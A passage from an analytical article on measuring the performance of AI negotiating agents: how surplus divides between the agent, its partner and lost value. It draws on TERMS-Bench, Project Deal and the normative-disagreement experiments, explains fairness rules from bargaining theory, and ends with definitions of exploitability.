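| Average surplus per deal | $75 | $100 |
| Own share | 66.7% | 40% |
| Return | $40 | $40 |
| Partner's average gain | $20 | $60 |
| Average destroyed value | $40 | $0 |

H destroys value, while K gives too much of it to its partners. If H reached every deal and found the best terms while keeping the same share of the value, it would earn $66.67 and its partners would gain too. K can earn more only at its partners' expense. A firm that knows only that its agent earned $40 can't tell whether the agent needs to find better deals or bargain harder.

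The identity fails if the evaluator averages the shares from individual deals. Suppose an agent gets $9 of a $10 surplus in one deal and $0.20 of a $2 surplus in another. Its average gain is $4.60, but its average share of 50% times the average surplus of $6 gives only $3. The correct own share is the total gain divided by the total surplus, which is $9.20 out of $12, or 77%.

Shares are also hard to interpret when someone loses money. In the loss-making contract from Liang and Xu's experiments, the buyer lost $239 and the seller earned $1,200, so the buyer's share was −25% and the seller's 125%. If the two sides lose $20 in total on a contract and the agent bears $15 of that, the agent's share is 75%, which looks like a good result. The dollar amounts should therefore appear next to the shares.

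Zhu and colleagues measure the total gained in mirror-play, where a model's average share is always half because it sits on both sides. They rank models by the share each one takes from other models in cross-play. Both measures are necessary because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80% of the achievable surplus in a job-offer exercise, significantly less than the 87% captured by pairs of business students. Yet Zhu and colleagues count it among the frontier models in cross-play over several issues. The cross-play exercises were different, so this isn't a clean comparison.

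Ranking models by their share of the surplus can also mislead, because it ignores how large the surplus is. A model that takes 60% of a $50 surplus ranks above one that takes 50% of a $100 surplus, although it earns $20 less.

### TERMS-Bench: the partner gets most of what the agent misses

Zhang and colleagues designed TERMS-Bench, published in May 2026, so that any difference between scores would come from the agent under test. Each of 13 language models bargains over one price with the same computer program. The program has a private price limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The evaluator has access to all three, but the model receives only prices and messages.

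In each of up to ten rounds, the program may accept the model's offer. It is more likely to accept as the offer gets better for it, its urgency increases and the deadline approaches. Otherwise, it usually moves its own price part of the way toward its limit. A language model then puts the decision into words but can't change it.

The program comes in six versions. Four differ in how strongly they react to the agent's concessions and whether their tone reveals their stance. A fifth adds noise to its prices and tone, and the sixth is a hardball negotiator. Each version plays 100 negotiations in each of three settings: an ordinary feasible one, a feasible one in which the program is more urgent than usual, and an infeasible one. Every model gets the same 1,800 negotiations.

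The main score covers only the feasible negotiations. Zhang and colleagues divide the agent's gain in each one by the gap between the two price limits and average the results, with impasses as zero. They call this surplus efficiency, and it has two factors:

surplus efficiency = agreement rate × conditional surplus

Conditional surplus is the agent's average share in the negotiations that end in a deal. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, this gives 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694.

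This formula does not include the average surplus per deal because every deal over price alone captures the whole surplus. "Efficiency" here is therefore the share of the available surplus that the agent took, whereas Zhu and colleagues use the word for how much both sides captured together.

The published figures are enough to work out where the rest went. The partner receives the agreement rate minus the surplus efficiency, and impasses destroy whatever remains:

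| Agent | Agreement rate | Agent's share of available surplus | Partner's share | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 29.9% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 26.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Program that concedes 30% per offer | 99.9% | 38.7% | 61.2% | 0.1% |
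| Program that concedes 1% per offer | 92.2% | 27.3% | 64.9% | 7.8% |

The last two rows are simple baselines that move a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

Claude Opus 4.6's score is missing 31% of the value, but almost 98% of that amount went to the partner and was not lost. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, the model's efficiency would be 99.3%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 scored within the margin of error of each other, but for different reasons. GLM-5.1 took a larger share of each deal (72.1% against 69.9%) but failed to reach agreement seven times as often.

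Eleven of the 13 models reached a deal in at least 97% of feasible negotiations, but their scores ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. None of the eleven destroyed more than 3% of the surplus, so the differences in score come almost entirely from how the surplus was divided. Doubao had the highest agreement rate of the 13 but the lowest score of the eleven. A marketplace operator who wants trades to happen would rank it first, while a firm choosing a model to bargain on its behalf would rank it near the bottom.

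GPT-4o-mini did worse than both baselines. It destroyed nearly half of the surplus and took only 36% of the surplus in the deals it did make.

The infeasible negotiations add little to the ranking. Twelve models made no deals in any of the 600, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. The program never trades at a loss, so the model always bears the loss from such a deal.

The ranking changed little when Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with ones based on 831 Amazon products. For the eleven models they ran on both sets, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90. The ranking changed more with difficulty. In the hardest of five groups of negotiations, where the price limits are close together or the partner is tougher, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 dropped seven places. A firm whose suppliers have thin margins might therefore choose a model other than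 the one ranked first overall.

### Why an agent takes less than it could

Even ideal bargaining against this partner wouldn't earn a score of 1, because the partner's limit is hidden from the agent. Zhang and colleagues computed a reference policy that is given the program's rules, tracks the probability of each possible type of partner, and plans ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.3% of its score, which implies that the reference policy takes about 91% of the surplus. The model missed 31 percentage points of the surplus, and the reference policy would have gained about 22 of them. The true figure may be lower, because the reference policy can read the program's stance more directly than a model can from the program's messages.

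To find out why a model falls short, Zhang and colleagues repeated negotiations with additional information. In one condition, the model received the correct probabilities for the partner's type, calculated from everything the partner had done so far. In another, it learned the actual type. They then split the gap between the model and the reference policy into three parts:

- inference = score with correct probabilities − ordinary score
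- uncertainty = score with the actual type − score with correct probabilities
- control = reference policy's score − score with the actual type

Suppose a model earns $60 on its own, $62 with the correct probabilities and $78 when told the type, while the reference policy earns $80. Of the $20 gap, $2 is inference, $16 is uncertainty and $2 is control. The results for four models, as shares of each model's gap, were:

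| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when given the correct probabilities, and knowing the partner's exact type barely helped, so its problem is how it uses information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models are held back mainly by having to decide under uncertainty.

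The last step compares players with different information, so that conclusion needs some care. A model that has learned the partner's type has more information than the reference policy, which has only probabilities. This helps explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could beat the reference policy and get a negative control term, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the policy's coarse grid of types and prices. It also means a control term of zero, like Grok 4.20's, doesn't show perfect play.

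A fairer test of bargaining skill gives the model the correct probabilities before comparing it with the reference policy, so that both work from the same beliefs. The gap between them is then the sum of the uncertainty and control terms. For all four models it is between 82% and 106% of the original gap, so supplying the probabilities did little to close that gap. The models received only a summary and might have done better with the full set of probabilities, but forming beliefs doesn't seem to be their main difficulty.

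Cosentino and colleagues' sellers similarly learned the buyer's priorities and mostly used them to accommodate the buyer. TERMS-Bench found a milder version of this. All 13 models earned less when the partner's tone honestly reflected its stance than when its tone was neutral, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the available surplus. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to models conceding too much to a friendly partner.

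None of these terms measures destroyed value. For a model that almost always agrees, better inference or control would only move money from the partner to the agent. The same applies to the version of TERMS-Bench that scores a merchant's profit. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the best feasible profit there, compared with 50% for the strongest baseline and 80% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this missed profit, which Zhang and colleagues describe as left on the table, goes to any supplier who negotiates a better price.

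### Capability can raise the total and worsen the division

In TERMS-Bench, the total value can change only when the parties fail to reach a deal. Testing whether better agents create more value or just take more of it requires games where the parties can trade across several issues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 language models for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The models divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided which public projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

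More capable models raised the total value that the players captured, and they also took more from weaker partners. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current frontier models.

These two results can easily leave the weaker side worse off. Suppose two equally weak agents capture $90 of a possible $100 and split it evenly. One firm then switches to a stronger agent, which takes $60 as the pair captures the full $100. Destroyed value falls from $10 to zero, but the other firm's gain falls from $45 to $40. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* warns that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee an improvement for everyone.

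The pattern varied with the game, and treaty bargaining was more stable under differences in capability than the other two. When the players' interests conflicted strongly, more capability didn't always help, and giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help in any case.

A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), measured exploitation in the item and treaty games by comparing the stronger agent's payoff with what it would have received under the Nash bargaining solution. In the budgeting game, the benchmark was Lindahl cost sharing, under which each party pays for a public project in proportion to its benefit. An exploitation score therefore depends on which division the evaluator considers fair, while the total payoff does not. The thesis also found that greater competition lowered total payoffs in all three games, and that in budgeting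 the bigger problem was coordinating on projects when money was scarce.

Factors other than capability also affect the split. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, the company that made a model was a better predictor of who gained from whom than the model's capability rank.

### Project Deal: real goods and a hidden transfer

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) raised the same question with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents bargained on Slack with no human involvement. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Afterward, participants exchanged the actual goods based only on the deals from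 one of the all-Opus markets.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku and got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill a little, because Anthropic could compare only completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding promising partners.

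The price effect is a transfer between buyer and seller. In one case, the same person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. The sale then creates $50 of value at either price, but the seller's share rises from 16% to 70%.

The two additional deals might be trades that Haiku would have missed, in which case Opus created value, or some may have come at the expense of people with Haiku, since each item could be sold only once and each buyer had a limited budget. The four markets closed 782 deals, an average of 195.5 each. The all-Opus market that counted closed 186, which gives no sign that better agents increase the total number of trades, though one market is weak evidence. Individual items were 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus seller,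 but this could be chance (p = 0.057).

A count of deals can't show how much was gained or who gained it. Participants discussed their price limits in the interviews, so a similar experiment could record those limits for every item and report the total gain separately from how it was divided.

The people who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which is consistent with chance. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect an unfavorable split, since people can't see the price a better agent would have got.

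### Similar totals from different behavior

Two groups of negotiators can also reach the same total while treating each other very differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program played the same trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. The game lasted nine turns, and on each turn one player offered chips of one color for chips of another.

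The program was Bayesian, meaning it kept track of the other players' possible values and ruled some out after each accepted or rejected offer. It always proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups of these programs captured 74% to 80% of the best possible total, depending on the number of colors. People and GPT-4o captured 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%. These language models date from 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models.

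In the three-color game, GPT-4o captured 62% and people 59%, but they traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models made generous offers that others readily accepted, sometimes giving up to five chips for one. The Bayesian programs asked for more than they gave, and the others often turned them down. But a rejected offer only used up a turn, and the groups of Bayesian programs still ended up with the highest total. An evaluator who counted rejections, or judged the programs by how selfish their offers were, would have expected a low total.

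Every group contained only one kind of player, so the average share was always a third, and the experiment couldn't show which kind would win in a mixed group. This matters most for the generous language models. Suppose a model values blue chips at $0.40 and trades five of them for one green chip worth $0.50 to both players. It loses $1.50. If the other player values blue chips at $0.60, that player gains $2.50, and the trade creates $1 overall. Among copies of the same model, each player sometimes gives and sometimes receives, so the generosity largely evens out. A Bayesian program never proposes a trade that would cost it money, so in a mixed group the gifts would probably go from the language models to the Bayesian programs.

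### When a fixed partner is the right test

Zhang and colleagues chose a programmed partner because a poor result between two language models could be due to either one. When every agent faces the same program in the same situations, the evaluator can compare their scores directly and calculate how well an ideal agent would have done. This design is right for a developer looking for a particular weakness, or a firm that knows what kind of partner its agent will meet.

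The results still depend on that partner. Of the two baselines in the table above, the one that conceded faster earned more overall and also took a larger share of each deal (38.7% against 29.6%). Another partner might have rewarded slower concessions. The program's rules also partly explain the high agreement rates. It never walks away in the early rounds, and later it does so only if the latest offer would lose it money. It also never increases its demands. A person or another learned agent might walk away early or repeat the same price until time ran out.

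More seriously, agents that would fail with each other can score well against a fixed partner. Suppose two parties have $100 to divide and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. The test partner accepts anything that leaves it at least $30. Agent T always demands $70 and agent U always demands $50. Both reach a deal with it every time, and T ranks first with a return of $70.

If firms on both sides of a market adopt T, each pair demands $140 in total and gets nothing. Two copies of U would have captured the full $100. The firms could not have foreseen this from the test log, because T had a perfect agreement rate and destroyed no value.

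Mirror-play would expose this problem immediately but miss the one-sided losses of agents that are generous to everyone. An evaluator who expects learned agents to meet each other should therefore also run cross-play and record the total and both shares for every pair. Even then, a joint failure may not be attributable to one agent. T and U together demand $120 and reach no deal, and either could have prevented that by asking for $20 less.

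## Choosing a fairness benchmark

An agent that takes 60% of the surplus may have bargained well or taken advantage of its partner. To tell which, an evaluator needs a benchmark for how the surplus should have been divided. Economists have proposed several, and the same agent can look fair under one and greedy under another.

Four rules are the most common. Each selects an outcome by looking at the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs:

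- utilitarian: the outcome with the largest sum of gains
- egalitarian: the outcome whose smallest gain is as large as possible
- Nash: the outcome with the largest product of gains
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: the efficient outcome that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal acceptable to both

The sum, the smallest gain and the product are welfare functions, which turn all the payoffs into one number. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets a condition on the payoffs instead.

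### One game, three answers

The rules conflict in the game with outcomes worth (4, 1) and (2, 2) that Stastny and colleagues used. Each player chooses between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and A's payoff comes first:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| A chooses Stravinsky | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

If both players can see the same coin, they can also let it decide for them. The rules then compare these outcomes:

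| Outcome | Average payoffs | Sum | Smallest | Product | Fraction of best gain (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 100%, 50% |
| Both choose Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 50%, 100% |
| A fair coin decides | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 75%, 75% |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and the other two select the coin flip. If the players go to Bach with probability p and to Stravinsky otherwise, their payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product of these payoffs, 4 + 2p − 2p², is largest when p is ½, which is the coin flip. Without a shared coin, the two concerts tie with a product of 4, so the Nash rule doesn't determine which to pick.

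The rules don't always conflict. In the item game, (10, 9) has a higher sum, smallest gain and product than (6, 10). Swapping the players' payoffs in the second deal gives (10, 6), which is worse than (10, 9) for one player and no better for the other. Any welfare function that treats the players alike and rises when one gains without the other losing must therefore prefer (10, 9). If lotteries are allowed, however, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select an 80% chance of (10, 9) and a 20% chance of (6, 10), which gives each player an expected payoff of 9.2.

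### Comparing one party's payoff with another's

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both need payoffs on a common scale, as destroyed value does. The egalitarian rule needs one because the evaluator has to tell which player gained less. Suppose the evaluator triples B's payoffs, so that Bach is worth (4, 3) and Stravinsky (2, 6). If the players must choose one concert, the utilitarian rule now selects Stravinsky and the egalitarian rule selects Bach. Each rule selects the concert that the other selected before the change, although neither player's preferences have changed.

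The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select the fair coin, because tripling B's payoffs triples every product and leaves every fraction the same. Nash built this independence from scale into his theory by treating each person's payoff scale as arbitrary. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, instead studied rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, which requires comparing one party's gains with the other's. The egalitarian rule is the case where the ratio is one to one.

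The conflict between the rules mostly disappears when the parties can pay each other and value money equally. If the seller will take no less than $40 and the buyer will pay no more than $60, three of the rules select a price of $50, and the utilitarian rule allows any price between those limits.

Even the rules that are unaffected by units depend on how the evaluator measures payoffs. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and bargains over the tariff, t, it will charge on European goods. If t can be anything from 0 to 1, the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash rule selects a tariff of ½. If the country is risk-averse, with a payoff of √t, the tariff falls to ⅓. The other rules also favor the Union in this case, with tariffs of 0.38 under the egalitarian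 and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules and 0.25 under the utilitarian rule. An evaluator who scores outcomes in money will therefore get a different benchmark from one who scores them in utility.

Some evaluators try to keep the sum but avoid the problem of units by rescaling each party's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Pivato (2007) calls this relative utilitarianism in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*. But as Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, selecting a compromise by normalizing payoffs can leave a party worse off than having no compromise.

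In Ali's voting game with four plans, if each group's worst plan counts as 0 and its best as 1, the plan that one group rightly vetoed scores 2.0, higher than the 1.9 for the plan that group had requested. An evaluator can prevent this by first removing every plan that leaves someone below the fallback. Two plans then remain, and the requested one scores higher on the sum, the smallest gain and the product.

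### What each rule gives up

Nash derived the product rule from a list of properties, or axioms, that a rule should have, and proved that it is the only rule that has them all. The outcome should be efficient, and players in identical positions should get identical payoffs. Changing the units of payoff should not change which outcome the rule selects, and neither should removing outcomes it did not select.

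The last axiom is the most disputed. Suppose the concert game had a third outcome worth (0, 3). The Nash rule would still select (3, 1.5), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would move to (2.4, 1.8), because B's best possible gain has risen from 2 to 3 and each player now gets 60% of its best. One can argue that B's better prospects strengthen its claim, or that the new outcome should make no difference because A would never have agreed to an outcome worth nothing to it. An evaluator who uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule must find each party's best acceptable deal, since missing it would shift the benchmark.

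In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that their rule is the only one that satisfies a different set of four axioms. They replaced the disputed axiom with the condition that if A's options improve while B's best possible gain stays the same, A must not end up with less.

A stronger condition would protect both parties, so that nobody loses when payoffs rise. Only the egalitarian rule comes close to meeting it. Suppose Bach was originally worth (2.5, 1), and A's payoff there then rises to 4. B's payoffs are the same as before at both concerts, but this is what each rule gives B if lotteries are allowed:

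| Rule | B's payoff before | B's payoff after |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | 2 | 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.71 | 1.5 |

Stastny and colleagues list the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule as satisfying the stronger condition in their table of axioms, but the last row is a counterexample. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) proves that, given some weak axioms, only egalitarian rules satisfy such a condition. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) similarly shows that a rule must equalize gains on some scale if it satisfies a condition on sequences of bargaining problems and three other conditions.

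When new options become available, even the egalitarian rule can leave one party worse off unless the two parties' gains were equal to start with. In the item game, allowing lotteries moves the egalitarian outcome from (10, 9) to (9.2, 9.2), so A loses 0.8 points.

All four rules are efficient and treat the two parties alike. They differ as follows:

| Rule | Needs a common scale? | Affected by outcomes it doesn't select? | Can a rise in payoffs hurt a party? |
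|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No | Not if gains were equal |
| Nash | No | No | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | Yes | Yes |

Nash meant his rule to predict what two highly rational people would expect from bargaining, and his symmetry axiom represented equal bargaining skill. Kıbrıs explains that later economists also read the rule as advice for an arbitrator. On Nash's reading, an agent that gets less than the rule predicts may just be the weaker negotiator. Calling that outcome unfair requires reading the rule as advice, and a separate argument that equal skill is the right standard.

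### Agents that succeed with their own kind

Suppose two firms each train a pair of agents to play the concert game repeatedly. One firm trains for the highest total payoff, and its agents always go to Bach and earn (4, 1). The other trains for the highest minimum payoff, and its agents always go to Stravinsky and earn (2, 2). Each pair does perfectly by its own firm's standard, but when an agent from one firm plays an agent from the other, one goes to Bach and the other to Stravinsky, and they get (0, 0) in every round.

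Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Agreeing on the Nash rule doesn't solve the problem unless the agents also use the same coin toss. If each tosses its own coin, they match only half the time and their average payoffs are (1.5, 0.75).

To test how learned agents handle such conflicts, they compared two games in which the fairness rules conflict with two in which they don't:

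| Game | Do fairness rules conflict? | Can a player gain by betraying a cooperative partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes |
| Coin Game | No | Yes |
| Repeated concert game | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses two points. In the asymmetric version, two coins appear at once. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player whose color matches can take the "disagreement coin". The players get the highest combined payoff by always taking the cooperation coin, but the division is fairer if the player who benefits less sometimes takes a disagreement coin.

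The experiments used two training methods. The first, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function, so its agents were sorted after training by the outcomes they reached. The second was a form of tit-for-tat for complex games. It learns a cooperative policy that maximizes a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimizes the partner's reward, and it switches to punishment when it detects a betrayal. For some of these agents, the welfare function was the sum of the players' rewards, and for others it was that sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

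### A score that accepts several standards

Judging these agents by a single welfare function would have taken a side in the disagreement under study. Stastny and colleagues therefore scored each outcome by whichever welfare function in a set made it look best:

normalized score = the highest value, over every welfare function w in the set, of [w(outcome) − w(failure)] ÷ [best possible w − w(failure)]

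Suppose the set of fairness standards contains the sum of the payoffs and the smallest payoff. In the concert game, Bach scores 5/5 on the sum and Stravinsky scores 2/2 on the smallest payoff, so both have a normalized score of 1. A mismatch scores 0. A pair therefore loses points for failing to coordinate, which is what the experiment needed to measure, and not for choosing one standard over the other.

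Agents from separate runs typically cooperated in the ordinary Coin Game, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma. In the two games where fairness rules conflict, cross-play scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. For the tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, the normalized scores were:

| One player's agent | Other player: sum | Other player: penalizes inequality | Other player: accepts either |
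|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalizes inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two conflicting agents scored only 0.12 in one arrangement of roles but 0.92 in the other, probably because only one of the players has a claim to extra coins. If that player takes them and its partner cares only about the sum, the partner mistakes this for betrayal and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues observed such mistaken punishment. With the roles reversed, the player with the claim doesn't ask for extra coins and its partner would have allowed them, so no conflict arises. Testing only one arrangement could have made the problem seem either severe or nonexistent.

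The agents in the last row and column switch to another welfare function when they detect that their partner is following it, and punish only behavior that fits neither function. Replacing one of the two conflicting agents with one of these raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was replaced. However, a partner that refuses to switch can exploit this flexibility.

The experiment shows what happens when agents with conflicting rules meet, but not how often separately trained agents would end up with them. Some agents trained to maximize the sum in the concert game learned to go to Stravinsky instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents settled on the fairer division. The researchers labeled the agents slightly closer to the highest sum "utilitarian", and pairing them with the others caused little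 extra failure. The tit-for-tat agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, while a firm's negotiator usually wouldn't know the other side's.

The normalized score also does not show who benefits. B gets twice as much at Stravinsky as at Bach, but both outcomes score 1. Averaging the scores can mislead too. If one pair always goes to Bach and another always goes to Stravinsky, their average normalized score is 1, but on average they reach only 90% of the best possible sum and 75% of the best possible minimum.

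The score also depends on the set of welfare functions. With only the sum and the minimum in the set, the fair coin scores 0.9, less than either concert, even though two of the four rules select this compromise. Adding the Nash product raises the coin's score to 1. Because the formula takes the highest value, adding a welfare function can never lower a score, so an evaluator who keeps adding them will accept more and more outcomes.

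### When the choice of rule hardly matters

*From Chats to Markets* reports the product, sum and minimum of the buyer's and seller's gains for five models on 160 tasks. Deals that failed or lost one side money count as zero. Here are the results as percentages of the highest possible value:

| Model | Product | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 54% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.6% | 43% | 25.2% |
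| GPT-5.4 | 24.0% | 41% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.2% | 35% | 16.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 17.6% | 29% | 17.0% |

The top three models have the same order on every measure. The bottom two trade places, but they are almost tied on the product and the minimum. Qwen's deals create more value, and InternVL's divide it a little more evenly. (The benchmark's own composite score puts GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude, partly because fewer of GPT-5.4's negotiations time out.)

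This agreement is partly built into the benchmark. Buyers and sellers can always adjust the price, so the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all select the outcome that creates the most value and splits it equally. The utilitarian rule selects the same contract terms but allows any split. Two agents following different rules therefore have much less to disagree about than in the concert game, where neither agent can compensate the other.

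The choice of measure affects the size of a result. Gemini scored lower in markets with several buyers or sellers than in one-to-one bargaining, by 10% on the sum, 17% on the product and 19% on the minimum.

Which model ranked first depended more on how the evaluator valued the contract terms than on the choice of welfare function. When the researchers rescored the same contracts assuming that each extra amount of a good term is worth less than the one before, Claude overtook Gemini on the product (0.071 against 0.068). An evaluator with limited time might do better to check the payoff scales than to compare more welfare functions.

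### Six parties and one left behind

Welfare measures have a different use in larger groups, where most parties can agree at the expense of one. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-ran a benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024. In it, six agents negotiate over five issues in a construction project. Each agent scores a deal from 0 to 100 and has a minimum acceptable score. A deal passes if at least five of the six reach their minimum, including the two with a veto.

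They measured the sum, minimum and product of the six scores to check that the agents weren't sacrificing one party to raise the total. They report that the minimum and product largely followed the sum, and show two charts as evidence, one of a weak model whose sum fell steeply during the negotiations and one of a strong model whose sum rose slightly. Two charts are too few to establish that the three measures would rank many models alike. The minimum is also the lowest raw score and doesn't account for each party's own threshold, so it can miss the party with the strongest complaint.

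Their other results suggest that the models often did leave one party below its minimum. Qwen2.5-72B reached a passing deal in 17 of 20 runs of the base game, and all 17 deals left one party below its minimum. Of the game's 55 passing deals, 12 satisfy all six parties, so a passing deal picked at random would satisfy everyone 22% of the time. GPT-4o reached fewer passing deals (15 of 20), but two of them satisfied all six parties. Qwen therefore ranks above GPT-4o if satisfying five parties is enough, but below it if a deal must satisfy all six.

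Rankings also changed from game to game. Mistral-Small reached passing deals in 80% of runs in the base game but in no runs of another game, where GPT-4o mini reached them in 55%. With only 20 runs per game, small differences mean little, but this one is too large to be chance.

### Fairness without comparing payoffs

Another standard is envy-freeness, which a division meets if no party would rather have what another received. The evaluator needs only each party's own valuations, so differences in units don't matter.

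In the item game, the even-looking split gives A items that A values at seven points, while A values B's items at only three. B values its own items at six points and A's at four. Neither player envies the other, although both would be better off at (10, 9). The two efficient deals are also envy-free, so the test doesn't distinguish between the three. It does rule out a deal in which A takes everything. The test works only when the parties divide things they could swap, so it is a poor fit for a price or a treaty.

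### Does every benchmark take a side?

Suppose A and B go to Bach and earn 4 and 1 points respectively. B's payoff is fair under the utilitarian rule, half a point too low under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, and a full point too low under the egalitarian rule. An evaluator who reports that B's agent "lost one point to exploitation" has therefore assumed the egalitarian rule, intentionally or not. A's firm would naturally argue for the utilitarian rule and B's firm for the egalitarian rule.

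The usual answer is to report results under several fairness rules instead of choosing one. This works well for many questions. A mismatch worth (0, 0) is a failure under all of them. Some efficient outcomes are also indefensible under any impartial welfare function. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, the players can choose between (15, 10) and (1, 11). An agent that holds out for (1, 11) is being unreasonable, because an impartial function ranks it the same as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). When the rules disagree, the reader learns that the verdict depends on a value judgment.

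An evaluator who reports several rules still has to choose which ones to include, where to set the disagreement point and, for the sum and the minimum, how to compare the parties' units. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can favor a particular agent, so it is better to fix them beforehand and publish each party's raw payoffs. A developer also can't avoid choosing between the rules by reporting more numbers, because an agent in the concert game has to go to one concert or the other.

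All four rules also treat two negotiations as identical if the possible payoffs and the disagreement payoffs are the same, however different the circumstances. As Kıbrıs notes, economists have criticized this. If A had promised B to go to Stravinsky, or had chosen the concert the last ten times, many people would think that B had the better claim, but neither fact would change the outcome that any of the four rules selects.

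## Measuring exploitability

An agent that does well with the partners an evaluator chose may still do badly against one that tries to beat it. Once a firm deploys a negotiating agent, its suppliers can probe it repeatedly, learn what makes it concede, and train their own agents to take advantage. Exploitability is meant to measure how badly an agent could do against such opponents, but researchers use the word for several different quantities. These quantities are closely linked in poker, but in bargaining they can lead to opposite conclusions.

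### Three quantities with one name

Let a and b be the strategies that agents A and B use, and let u be A's payoff. Then:

- A's regret = the most A could earn from any strategy while B keeps playing b, minus u(a, b)
- NashConv = A's regret + B's regret
- A's loss to a hostile partner = u(a, b) − u(a, h), where h is the strategy of a partner that takes advantage of A

Regret measures the opportunities A missed, and A's loss to a hostile partner measures how exploitable A is. NashConv measures how far the pair is from an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

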